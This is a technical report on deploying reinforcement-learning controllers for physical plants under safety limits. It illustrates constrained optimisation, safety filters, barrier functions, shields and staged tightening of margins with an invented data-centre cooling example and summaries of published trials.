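# Deploying learned controllers under safety constraints: staged limits, simulation testing, runtime monitoring and backup control

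## Learned controllers, safety constraints and why deployment is hard

A learned controller is a program that runs a physical system using a rule learned from data or trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer. Engineers call the physical system, such as a chiller, a walking robot or a car, the plant. They call the rule that turns observations into actions the policy, and it is usually a neural network. A safety constraint is a limit the controller must stay within. It can apply to the controller's actions, the state of the plant, or some unwanted quantity that adds up over time.

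The main attraction of learned controllers is usually efficiency. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. A learned controller alternated daily with the existing one for three months at each site, and it used about 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other. Such trials are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on learned building control had tested the controller in a real building. The rest used only simulation, where a controller's mistakes do no physical damage.

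### The control loop

Every controller sits in a loop with a sensor, an actuator and the plant it controls. The sensor measures something about the plant, the controller computes a command, and the actuator, such as a valve, fan or motor, carries it out. The plant responds, which changes the next measurement. In large installations the loops are stacked. An upper controller chooses a setpoint, meaning a target value such as a water temperature, and a lower loop adjusts a valve until the measurement reaches it.

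This report uses an invented example throughout, a server hall whose cooling plant must never let the air entering the servers exceed 27 °C. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a learned controller reads the temperatures, the server load and the weather, then chooses the setpoint for the chilled water and the speed of the fans. The fixed rules that previously ran the plant are still installed. The hall and its trials are fictional, but the numbers are realistic. The case study in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), which uses a detailed simulation of a real data centre, keeps the inlet air between 18 and 27 °C, and Luo and colleagues also worked in five-minute steps.

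The hall's old controller is rule-based: a list of conditions and responses, such as "start the second chiller when the load passes 70%". Below it sit PID loops, the commonest controllers in industry. A PID controller looks at the error $e$, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes its command from the error's present size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change:

$$u = K_p\left[e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right]$$

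The constants $K_p$, $T_i$ and $T_d$ set the strength of the three terms. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues show the effect of the accumulated sum in a simulated heated room. When the outdoor temperature drops by 3 K, a controller with only the first term settles 0.33 K away from its setpoint, because it needs some remaining error to hold the valve open. With the sum added, the controller keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone. Building engineers mostly leave out the third term, since rooms respond too slowly for it to help much.

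Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over some time horizon, subject to the limits (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). The controller carries out only the first action, then solves the problem again using new measurements. It has the advantage of including the limits directly in the calculation, but it depends heavily on the model. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites an earlier result in which plain rules outperformed model predictive control once the model's uncertainty passed roughly 67%.

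Nobody writes a learned policy's rules, and usually nobody can read them from the trained network. An engineer can inspect and dispute a written rule such as "start the second chiller at 70%", but not a few hundred thousand network weights, so confidence has to come from tests and from the system around the policy. It therefore matters a good deal what the policy controls within the loop. The heating controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) only adjusts a thermostat setpoint within a fixed comfort range and leaves the heating plant to the existing PID loop. A policy that commands a robot's joints may have much less conventional control beneath it.

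### Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce such a policy. At each step $t$, the controller receives a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. In Luo and colleagues' system, the state was a list of 50 measurements, the action was a list of 12 settings, and the reward was minus the energy the plant used during that five-minute step.

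Nothing in that reward mentions temperature, and the cheapest way to run a cooling plant is to switch it off. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for overheating, but then somebody must decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to elicit such numbers from the people who ran the buildings. The alternative is to keep the limit separate from the reward. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give the standard form, known as a constrained Markov decision process:

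$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \ell$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $c_t$ is a cost the plant incurs at step $t$, and $\ell$ is the cost limit. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and give later steps less weight. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything random: the weather, the load, the starting state and any chance in the policy's choices. In the server hall, $c_t$ could be 1 for every five-minute step in which the inlet air is above 27 °C and 0 otherwise.

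This form is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract a weighted cost from the reward and tune the weight until the average cost falls below the limit. Many of the best-known algorithms in the field solve this version of the problem, although it is the one that fits the server hall worst.

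### Three kinds of guarantee

A limit on expected cost constrains an average. Two other kinds of limit are common. An every-step limit requires the plant to stay within bounds at each step of every run. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of violation, requires the plant to stay within bounds for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$.

A small example shows how much these differ. Each run lasts one day, and there is no discounting. The operator could allow an average of one five-minute step above 27 °C per day, or could instead allow violations on at most 5% of days. Policy A has no violation on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth it leaves the hall too warm for 60 steps, or five hours. Policy B lets the air exceed 27 °C for one step every second day.

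| | Average steps above 27 °C per day (limit: 1) | Days with any violation (limit: 5%) | No step ever above 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.6, met | 1%, met | broken |
| Policy B | 0.5, met | 50%, broken | broken |

Both policies satisfy the constrained problem as written, but neither is acceptable where the temperature must not exceed 27 °C. The chance constraint rejects B, whose violations last five minutes, but accepts A, which could overheat the servers for an afternoon. Under both measures, a step at 27.1 °C counts the same as a step at 40 °C unless the designer makes the cost grow with the excess.

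Discounting adds another distortion. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a violation in the last step of the day counts about 5.6% as much as one in the first step, even though the servers are just as hot.

Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. An operator who wants violations on at most 5% of days can therefore require an average of at most 0.05 violating steps per day, without discounting, and any policy that meets this requirement will also meet the 5% limit. However, the requirement also rejects some policies that meet the limit. Policy A has a violation on only 1% of days but would fail because it averages 0.6 violating steps per day. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they extend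 a training method to work with the probability directly.

Operators also need to know what period a stated probability covers. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety so that the constraint holds at each step with some probability $p$. If $p$ is 99.9% and violations are independent, a day of 288 five-minute steps has a 25% chance of at least one violation. Real violations cluster, because a hall that is too hot now will probably still be too hot in five minutes. Fewer days would therefore be affected, but an operator cannot work out how many from the per-step figure alone.

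*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and softer ones for preferences, recoverable violations and exploration in simulation. The 27 °C limit needs a hard guarantee that applies at every step. Even that guarantee is conditional, because no policy can keep to the limit if every chiller loses power. It holds only while disturbances stay within stated bounds, and someone has to justify those bounds.

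### Limits on actions and limits on future states

Limits on a controller's commands are much easier to guarantee than limits on future temperatures. If the chilled water must never be set below 6 °C, the software can block any lower setpoint, whatever the network computes. Future temperatures depend on the plant, the weather and the servers as well as on the command, so checking the command isn't enough to keep them within limits. Luo and colleagues distinguish between 59 constraints on actions, which their controller had to satisfy without exception, and 24 on future sensor readings, which it could only predict.

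At each step they sampled about 100,000 actions that met every action constraint. A group of neural networks then predicted what each action would do to the constrained readings, and the software discarded any action for which

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ the spread among the networks, $\alpha$ a chosen degree of caution and $u$ the limit. From the remaining actions the controller mostly took the one with the lowest predicted energy use. (This is a relative of the safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe.) The procedure respects the limits if the predictions are right, which is as much as Luo and colleagues promised. In the live trial for which they give the detailed record, the controller kept within the limits on readings most of the time, at about the same rate as the old rules. They note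 that some of the limits were simply too tight, so that both controllers broke them.

Guaranteed limits create problems too. Facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so exactly, and the constraints on actions sometimes contradicted one another, leaving no permitted action. Permitted actions also don't guarantee that the plant is safe, because the server hall can heat up while every setpoint is within its range.

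Delay makes state limits hard to enforce. Suppose the inlet air is at 26.5 °C, the load is climbing, and a second chiller needs fifteen minutes to deliver cold water. The hall is still within its 27 °C limit, but it may already be too late to keep it there. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. An alarm at 27 °C only checks whether the hall is in the safe set, but an operator needs to know whether it is in the feasible set.

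### Why good results in training do not settle safety

A policy that has met its limits through months of simulated operation might still break them on the plant, for at least four reasons.

Distribution shift is a change that makes operating conditions differ from those in training or testing. Averages and probabilities are calculated over a particular set of conditions, so a guarantee based on last year's conditions does not carry over to new ones. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that train policies under cost constraints. The task was to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Policies that kept to the limits for the patients in training frequently broke them for patients with a different metabolism. Because the patients were simulated, the results don't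 show how often this would happen in a clinic, but they show that the problem is not limited to one algorithm. In the server hall, a similar shift would occur if a new row of machines gave off twice the heat. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a limit engineers fixed at design time may also later be too loose or needlessly strict.

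The second reason is partial observation, which means that the controller's measurements don't capture everything relevant to its decisions. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, studied a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory. Its storage tanks hold water in layers of different temperature, and the three sensors in each tank could not give the controller an accurate measure of the stored heat. The server hall may have a hot corner that no sensor covers. Two situations can then produce identical readings but need different actions, and a policy that receives only the readings cannot distinguish them.

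Wear changes the plant even if nobody touches it. Luo and colleagues report that mineral scale, biofilm and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and that cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump back when a technician recalibrates them. Drift is a particular problem for safety limits because if the hall's sensor reads one degree low, air at 27.8 °C shows up as 26.8 °C, and every check that relies on that sensor passes.

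The last reason is that a training algorithm searches for whatever scores highest in the model, and some of the highest scores occur where the model is wrong in the policy's favour. A model that is accurate on average offers limited protection, because the search can move the policy into regions where the model is poor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as a well-known failure. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state, and then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator. Every learned simulator that Singh had trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. The simulator released by the original developers did produce walking policies,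 as did a few close copies of it. Singh also retrained 18 copies of the released simulator that all predicted the test physics more accurately than the original over short horizons, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh built the physics simulator by hand and used no real robot, so the result concerns disagreement between two models. Even so, a policy that fails when the simulator changes is a poor candidate for hardware.

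There is less evidence from machines in the water. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) restricted a robotic fish's policy to moderate swimming motions, reasoning that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". It never tested an unrestricted policy on the fish, so that explanation remains untested there. Luo and colleagues met a related problem in real data. The old rules had repeated many of the same actions for months, and networks trained on that record often made predictions that did not depend on the actions. Their prediction error was still low because the recorded actions hardly varied, but such networks are useless for choosing between actions.

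On a real plant these causes occur together and are hard to separate. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the learned controller let the supply temperature fall short of its target by 0.9 K in simulation and by 3.5 K on the plant, while the rule-based controller fell short by 1.1 K in both. The plant trial lasted only three days, compared with 90 days in simulation, and the starting conditions differed between runs. Still, the learned controller did better than the rule-based one in simulation and worse on the plant, on the measure that the factory's heat supply depends on. Engineers call the difference between a simulator's response and the plant's the sim-to-real gap.

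### The usual advice

The usual advice for these difficulties is to use several layers of protection, including a check on each action before the plant carries it out. Under this approach, engineers start with limits much tighter than the plant needs and loosen them in stages as evidence builds up. They test the policy at length in a simulator that they have compared with the real plant, and search there for the conditions that make it fail. They then run trials on the plant, first in shadow mode, where the policy receives live data and the software records its actions without carrying them out. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling system that switches between shadow mode and control by the policy. The policy may take control after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or when an operator allows it, and it loses control automatically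 if the measured rate reaches 0.60. Those thresholds would be far too loose for a limit like the server hall's. Once the policy is in control, engineers monitor it for faults and unfamiliar conditions, and keep a simpler backup controller ready, along with a safe stop and a person who can take over. The 2025 official guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, gives similar advice.

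## Checking and correcting each action before it is carried out

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant. In the server hall, it would run every five minutes, after the network has chosen a chilled-water setpoint and a fan speed and before the building's software passes them on. The filter predicts how the proposed action will affect the inlet air and compares the prediction with the limit. If the prediction is within the limit, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter must supply a different command, and filters differ considerably in how they do this.

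Some filters reject the proposed action and choose the best from a list of alternatives. Others replace it with a cautious action, such as full cooling. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a common version that accepts an action if it leads to a state in an approved set and otherwise applies a backup policy. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that replacement is often the easiest method to build and that it did best in a recent benchmark. A drawback is that a setpoint half a degree too high can trigger the same response as one ten degrees too high.

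Projection is gentler. The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{T}(s,a) \le C$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's proposal, $\hat{T}(s,a)$ the predicted temperature and $C$ the limit the filter works to. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made this cheap enough to run at every step. They trained a small network to output a list of sensitivities $g$, which give the effect of each part of the action on the constrained reading, so that the prediction becomes $T + g^\top a$. The nearest permitted action then has an exact formula:

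$$a^{*} = \pi(s) - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{T + g^\top \pi(s) - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

Suppose the server hall is at 26.5 °C and the filter's upper limit is 26.8 °C. Over the next five minutes, each degree added to the water setpoint warms the air by 0.3 °C, and each extra 10 percentage points of fan speed cools it by 0.4 °C. The policy proposes raising the setpoint by 2 °C and leaving the fans alone, which would take the air to 27.1 °C. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2$. The filter therefore raises the setpoint by only 1.64 °C and speeds up the fans by 4.8 percentage points, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 26.8 °C.

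Which safe action is "closest" depends on the units. If the designer had counted fan speed in single points instead of tens, the same formula would have cut the setpoint rise to about 1.0 °C and barely changed the fan speed. Both corrections are safe according to the model, but they use different amounts of energy, so someone has to decide how much fan speed is equivalent to a degree of water temperature.

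The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues defend this for an object moving among obstacles, since usually only one wall is nearest. A cooling plant can reach a temperature limit and a flow limit together, and the filter then needs a general optimisation routine. Dalal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Across ten training runs per task, the filtered policy never broke a limit. Without a filter, a policy penalised for approaching the walls still committed many violations at every penalty margin they tried. The filter began correcting actions before the object reached the wall, which allowed for the object's momentum.

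### Prediction plus a margin for uncertainty

All these responses depend on the test that decides whether an action is acceptable. Luo and colleagues added $\alpha$ standard deviations to the networks' mean prediction before comparing it with the limit. With $\alpha = 2$ and a limit of 27 °C, a prediction of 26.2 ± 0.3 °C passes, because 26.2 + 0.6 is 26.8. A prediction of 26.0 ± 0.6 °C is cooler but fails, because the networks disagree more about it and the total is 27.2 °C.

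If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action exactly at the threshold would break the limit about 2% of the time with $\alpha = 2$ and 16% of the time with $\alpha = 1$. These percentages are only a rough guide. The standard deviation measures disagreement among networks trained on the same data, and such networks can agree on a wrong answer. (Engineers can also use the disagreement as an alarm while the plant is running.)

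The prediction must also cover a long enough period. Luo and colleagues trained their networks to predict the highest or lowest value each constrained reading would take over the next 15 minutes. This catches an action that warms the hall slowly, if the warming occurs within that time.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function handles the approach to a limit differently. The designer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive within the limits and zero at the boundary, then restricts how quickly $h$ may shrink. For the server hall, the simplest choice is $h = 27 - T$, with the rule

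$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge 0.8\,h(s_t)$$

At 25 °C, $h$ is 2 and must be at least 1.6 after the next step, so the hall may warm by at most 0.4 °C. At 26 °C it may warm by 0.2 °C, and at 27 °C it may not warm at all. A hall that starts at 25 °C and warms as fast as the rule allows would be at about 26.9 °C an hour later, still under the limit. The factor 0.8 sets how early the filter starts to limit warming. From 25 °C, a factor of 0 would let the air reach 27 °C in one step, while 0.95 would allow only 0.1 °C of warming.

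For many machines the rule is linear in the command, so finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem. A computer can solve it at every step and enforce the limit each time, as the server hall needs, without simulating hours ahead.

However, this works only if some available action satisfies the rule in every state where $h$ is zero or more. The simple $h$ fails this condition in the server hall. Suppose the air is at 26.5 °C and warming by 0.2 °C every five minutes, and a second chiller needs 15 minutes to start. The rule allows 0.1 °C of warming, but nothing the controller can do will hold the air to that. A better choice subtracts the warming that will happen while the chiller starts. If $r$ is the warming per five-minute step, then

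$$h = 27 - T - 3r$$

In the same situation, $h$ is now −0.1, which correctly classes the hall as already unsafe. The designer has to know about the chiller's delay to write this function. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that finding a suitable function for a complex system is not straightforward, and that handling uncertainty is still difficult.

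### Shields

A shield works out the permitted actions from a model, so there is no need to guess a good function. The model can be much simpler than the plant because it only has to describe behaviour that affects safety, but it must include everything that could happen after each action.

A very small model of the server hall might have three temperature bands (below 25 °C, 25 to 26 °C, and 26 to 27 °C) and record whether the second chiller is running. Each step lasts 15 minutes. With one chiller running, the air can warm by at most one band per step. The second chiller takes one step to start, and with both running the air never warms. The computation works backwards from the 27 °C limit. In the top band with one chiller, the air may pass the limit before the second chiller can help, so the computation removes that state from the safe set. In the middle band with one chiller, leaving the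 second off could lead to the removed state, so the only permitted action is to start it. In the lowest band, both choices are safe. No other states need to be removed, so the computation stops, and the result is a table of the actions permitted in each state. The software can use the table to replace unsafe proposals or to offer the policy only permitted actions, which researchers call masking.

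If the plant starts in an approved state and the model includes every possible outcome, the plant never breaks the limit. This is a stronger guarantee than the other two designs usually give. However, engineers can only compute full tables for small models, because ten bands for each of 50 measurements would give $10^{50}$ states.

Shields can also keep a system safe while preventing it from doing its job. Jin and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves from cell to cell. They trained the robot on one map, then put obstacles across its route. Without a shield, it crashed. A plain shield replaced each unsafe move with "stop", so the robot stood in front of the obstacle indefinitely. A shield that also planned one step ahead found a way round that was about 6% longer than the best route, but it needed 1.15 seconds of computing per step, and planning two steps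 ahead took 1.76 seconds. On another map, a closed gate blocked the route until it opened at the third step. The plain shield did best there because waiting was the right decision.

### The commercial chiller trials of 2022

The best evidence for filters on working plants comes from trials run by Luo and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and Google, with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The team adapted the method from Google's system for cooling its own data centres, but the commercial plants had more equipment to control and less stable demand.

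The controller used 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and adjusted 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps and cooling towers running. An ensemble of ten networks made the predictions, and the team set $\alpha$ to 1, a fairly mild level of caution. Every day they retrained the networks on all the data so far, including about 300 new examples. In one decision in 20, the controller explored by choosing among actions that looked promising but uncertain, after the filter had removed those it predicted would break a limit.

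The savings of about 9% and 13% are relative to Trane's rules, which engineers had tuned before the trials. For a fair comparison, the team matched hours with similar weather and load and discarded the first two hours after each change of controller. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with heavy demand, the equipment ran close to capacity, so the controller had fewer options. The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so they provide less evidence about performance at the height of summer, when a cooling plant has the least room for error.

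The filter alone could not enforce the limits. For example, a chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding whether to turn one off required a two-hour forecast. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers wrote rules for the number of chillers and used the networks for the other decisions. They also found that the constraints barred the learned controller from some actions that were routine under the old rules, and worked with Trane to relax them.

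Control returned automatically to the old rules if the filter left no action to choose from or if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either company could also take the learned controller out of service by hand, but only a Trane operator could switch it back on. The building's own software also checked every command and could change it.

Much of the remaining work concerned the predictions that the filter relied on. The team used engineering knowledge to write a few dozen tests that would catch networks that ignored the proposed action. One example was checking how predicted energy use changed when one chiller ran instead of two at low load. The team then decided whether to deploy a new model based mainly on its combined score on these tests. The old rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, but their actions were repetitive,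 and the team found that training only on data from the learned controller's own operation helped.

The trials tested the filter together with hand-written rules and people ready to step in, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. The team never ran the controller without the filter, because seasons and equipment changed too much for a fair comparison within three months.

There is little published evidence of deployment since then. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control based on their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production facility. The 28 include studies from before 2022, and cover scheduling of computing work as well as cooling. The review also mentions prediction models that very large data centres use to tune cooling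 setpoints and flag unreasonable operating conditions. The short factory heating trial by Lademann and colleagues is a later and less successful test on a real plant.

### Where filters fail

A filter's model can be wrong, and optimizing the actions tends to exploit its errors, as it does in training. *V-OCBF* (2025) tested several learned barrier filters on a simulated ground vehicle by adding random noise of up to 5%, 10% and 20% of the range of control actions, and found that the share of safe runs fell only slightly. This is encouraging, but random errors partly cancel out over time. A consistent error, such as a dirty chiller always cooling less than the model predicts, would be a harder test.

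The filter works better when its network is trained on more varied data. Dalal and colleagues found that choosing a new random action at every step produced a better filter than holding one random action fixed throughout each run, even though the network predicted more accurately with fixed actions. However, collecting varied data on a real plant requires running it with unusual and sometimes inefficient settings.

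A stronger remedy is to use a model whose bounds contain every response the plant could give, then accept an action only if all of those responses are safe. Walter and colleagues take this approach, known as reachability analysis. It reduces performance because the filter also blocks actions that would have been safe. If the hall might warm by anything from 0.1 to 0.5 °C in a step, the filter must allow for 0.5 °C every time. The bounds also grow quickly with the time horizon. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step in any direction. After three steps, by their count, it could be in any of 25 cells, over half of their grid. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) aims to make the filter less restrictive by sampling many possible future action sequences and overriding the policy only when a safe one is unlikely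 to exist. This method needs more computing at each step and provides a probability of safety rather than certainty.

Sometimes no safe action is left. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional filter had to solve an optimisation problem at each step to correct the actions of a simulated moving object. Under strong noise the solver found no solution, so the filter stopped working when it was most needed. The paper's own filter replaces the solver with a trained network and a fixed calculation, and had no violations in the same tests. This calculation always returns an answer, but the answer can be unsafe, and the paper describes the design as a compromise between safety assurance and practicality.

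On the chiller plants, the remedy was to return control to the old rules. This is sensible as long as those rules can still bring the plant back to a safe state. If the hall is at 26.9 °C with no spare chiller running, no controller can do much. A filter should therefore refuse actions that lead to such states, even if they satisfy the limit now. The shield's backward calculation does this, as does a barrier function that accounts for the chiller's starting time. Refusing these actions shrinks the operating envelope, so the second chiller in the server hall starts earlier and more often than proves necessary.

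Sensor errors are harder to spot, because a filter that relies on a faulty sensor can miss a violation. In the chiller trials, temperature sensors inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared water pipe, although they should have agreed. The limit was 45 °F on the main sensor, and the learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet it. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful ability to correct for miscalibration, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F low, the same learning would have pushed the real water temperature past its limit while every check passed.

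The usual remedies are a second, independent sensor and a wider margin. If a sensor is accurate to within 0.5 °C, the filter should use a limit of 26.5 °C instead of 27 °C, which uses more energy all year round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that control machines, adds that filters need fresh measurements with justified error bounds. When a sensor dropped out briefly in the chiller trials, the software filled the gap with a recent value, which kept the controller running but left the filter checking old data. *Physical AI* also warns that a separate checker is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the controller, and that a fault in a shared power supply can affect both.

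Delay limits what a filter can change. If chilled water takes ten minutes to reach the server hall, the air over those ten minutes depends on commands the controller has already sent. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore predicts the state at the end of the delay and applies the barrier rule to that prediction. The filter cannot affect the first ten minutes after it starts, so the plant must already be on a safe course. Prediction errors also weaken the guarantee. If they are large, the plant may leave the safe set, and larger errors may take it further outside.

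A late correction can itself cause oscillation. A filter that starts cooling the hall hard ten minutes after the air became too warm may still be cooling when the air is already cold, and the temperature then swings back and forth. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyses this problem for simple linear systems with one limit. A plant that is stable under its normal controller can become unstable while the filter intervenes, and the paper calculates how much delay or error in the correction the system can tolerate. The calculation requires a linear model, which engineers would have to justify for their own plant.

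Computing time adds to the delay. Luo and colleagues' controller had one minute to make each decision, and even a coarse grid of settings gave about 10 million combinations. It met the deadline by using the action constraints to rule out most combinations before the networks scored any. A robot that needs a new command every few milliseconds has to use a much simpler check.

### Training a policy behind a filter

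If engineers add a filter only after training, the policy may depend on actions the filter won't allow. Walter and colleagues warn that such a policy can perform poorly or fail outright because it never learned a safe way to do the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also cites reports of policies that repeatedly attempt unsafe actions because their training gave them no information about the filter. The paper proposes filtering every action during training as well, and proves that filtering need not lower the best performance a policy can reach within the limits.

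A policy can be trained with a safety filter in two ways. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the training algorithm receives only the result. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy itself, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the filtered one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in theory and in simulation.

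Whether the filter is placed in the environment or inside the policy, training suffers from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which different proposals become the same safe action. If the highest safe water setpoint is 9 °C, proposals of 10, 12 and 15 °C all become 9 °C and earn the same reward, so the algorithm cannot learn from the reward that 10 is nearly right and 15 is far off. Many algorithms improve the policy using a critic, a second network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives all three proposals the same score, which provides no direction for improving the policy. An inaccurate critic may score them differently, which sometimes helps by accident. With the filter inside the policy, the problem is unavoidable, because a small change to a proposal of 12 °C does not change the filtered action.

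In theory, the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or built into the policy. Markgraf and colleagues also proved that the two approaches produce identical training updates for one family of algorithms, which use policies with some randomness and a critic that scores states instead of actions. The approaches differ for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. With a standard algorithm for such policies, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better results on three of four simulated tasks: flying a quadrotor, steering a point between obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump while keeping rooms between 18 and 24 °C. Building the filter into the policy was slightly better on the fourth task, balancing a pendulum. Several training runs with the built-in filter failed to settle on a good policy.

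The usual fix is to penalise the policy according to the size of each correction, so that 15 °C scores worse than 10 °C. With the filter in the environment, a strong penalty cut the average number of interventions on the quadrotor from 194 to 46 per test run and slightly improved performance. The same penalty made the average return about four times worse on the pendulum, where the filter had hardly ever intervened, so designers have to tune the penalty for each task. With suitable penalties, the built-in filter matched or beat the other approach on every task for this algorithm, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. For most projects, putting the filter in the environment is the sensible starting point, because training is faster and the training algorithm stays unchanged.

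A policy trained behind a filter can come to rely on it. If the filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and the policy receives no penalty, training does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions. Sometimes the policy improves anyway. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy learning to steer a drifting car needed heavy correction at first and much less later. But in *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained with only a filter did well in simulation while the filter was on and much worse once the researchers removed it. Policies trained with both a filter and a safety term in the reward could still reach the goal without the filter.

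Researchers disagree about whether this matters. *FAITH* (2026) deliberately leaves safety out of the reward, so that the policy has a single aim and adapts to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues for using exactly the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Both positions are reasonable if the filter is always running and always right. On a plant with drifting sensors and ageing chillers, the filter will sometimes be off or wrong, so a policy that relies on it leaves the hall with one layer of protection where the operator believed there were two. The safety term in the reward partly fixes this, but it adds another weight to tune and may reduce efficiency. Engineers can also check for the problem by switching the filter off in simulation and counting how often the policy breaks the limit.

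## Starting with tight limits and loosening them in stages

A safety filter depends on accurate predictions, but nobody knows how accurate they will be when a learned controller first runs a real plant. Engineers therefore start with a wide safety margin, which is the distance between the limit the controller works to and the limit the plant must never pass. They narrow the margin as they collect measurements from the plant.

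They can loosen other restrictions besides the numerical limit. In the server hall, they might restrict the range of actions at first, allowing chilled-water setpoints only between 7 and 9 °C although the equipment can deliver 6 to 14 °C. They might use the controller only in mild weather with a server load below 60%, and let the old rules run the plant the rest of the time. They can also restrict the controller's authority. It may begin by recommending actions that an operator carries out by hand, then act on its own while an operator watches, and later run without continuous supervision.

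It makes sense to loosen these restrictions one at a time. If engineers raise the temperature limit, extend the setpoint range and send the night operator home all at once, and the hall overheats within a week, they will struggle to tell which change caused it.

### Working out the first margin

A first margin comes from adding up everything that could make the air warmer than the controller expects. Suppose the hall's temperature sensor is accurate to within 0.3 °C and the model's predictions to within 0.7 °C. A sudden jump in server load could also warm the air by 0.5 °C between two decisions, before the controller can react. The working limit is then

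$$27 - (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 25.5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The filter example in the previous section used a working limit of 26.8 °C, which would leave only 0.2 °C for all three.

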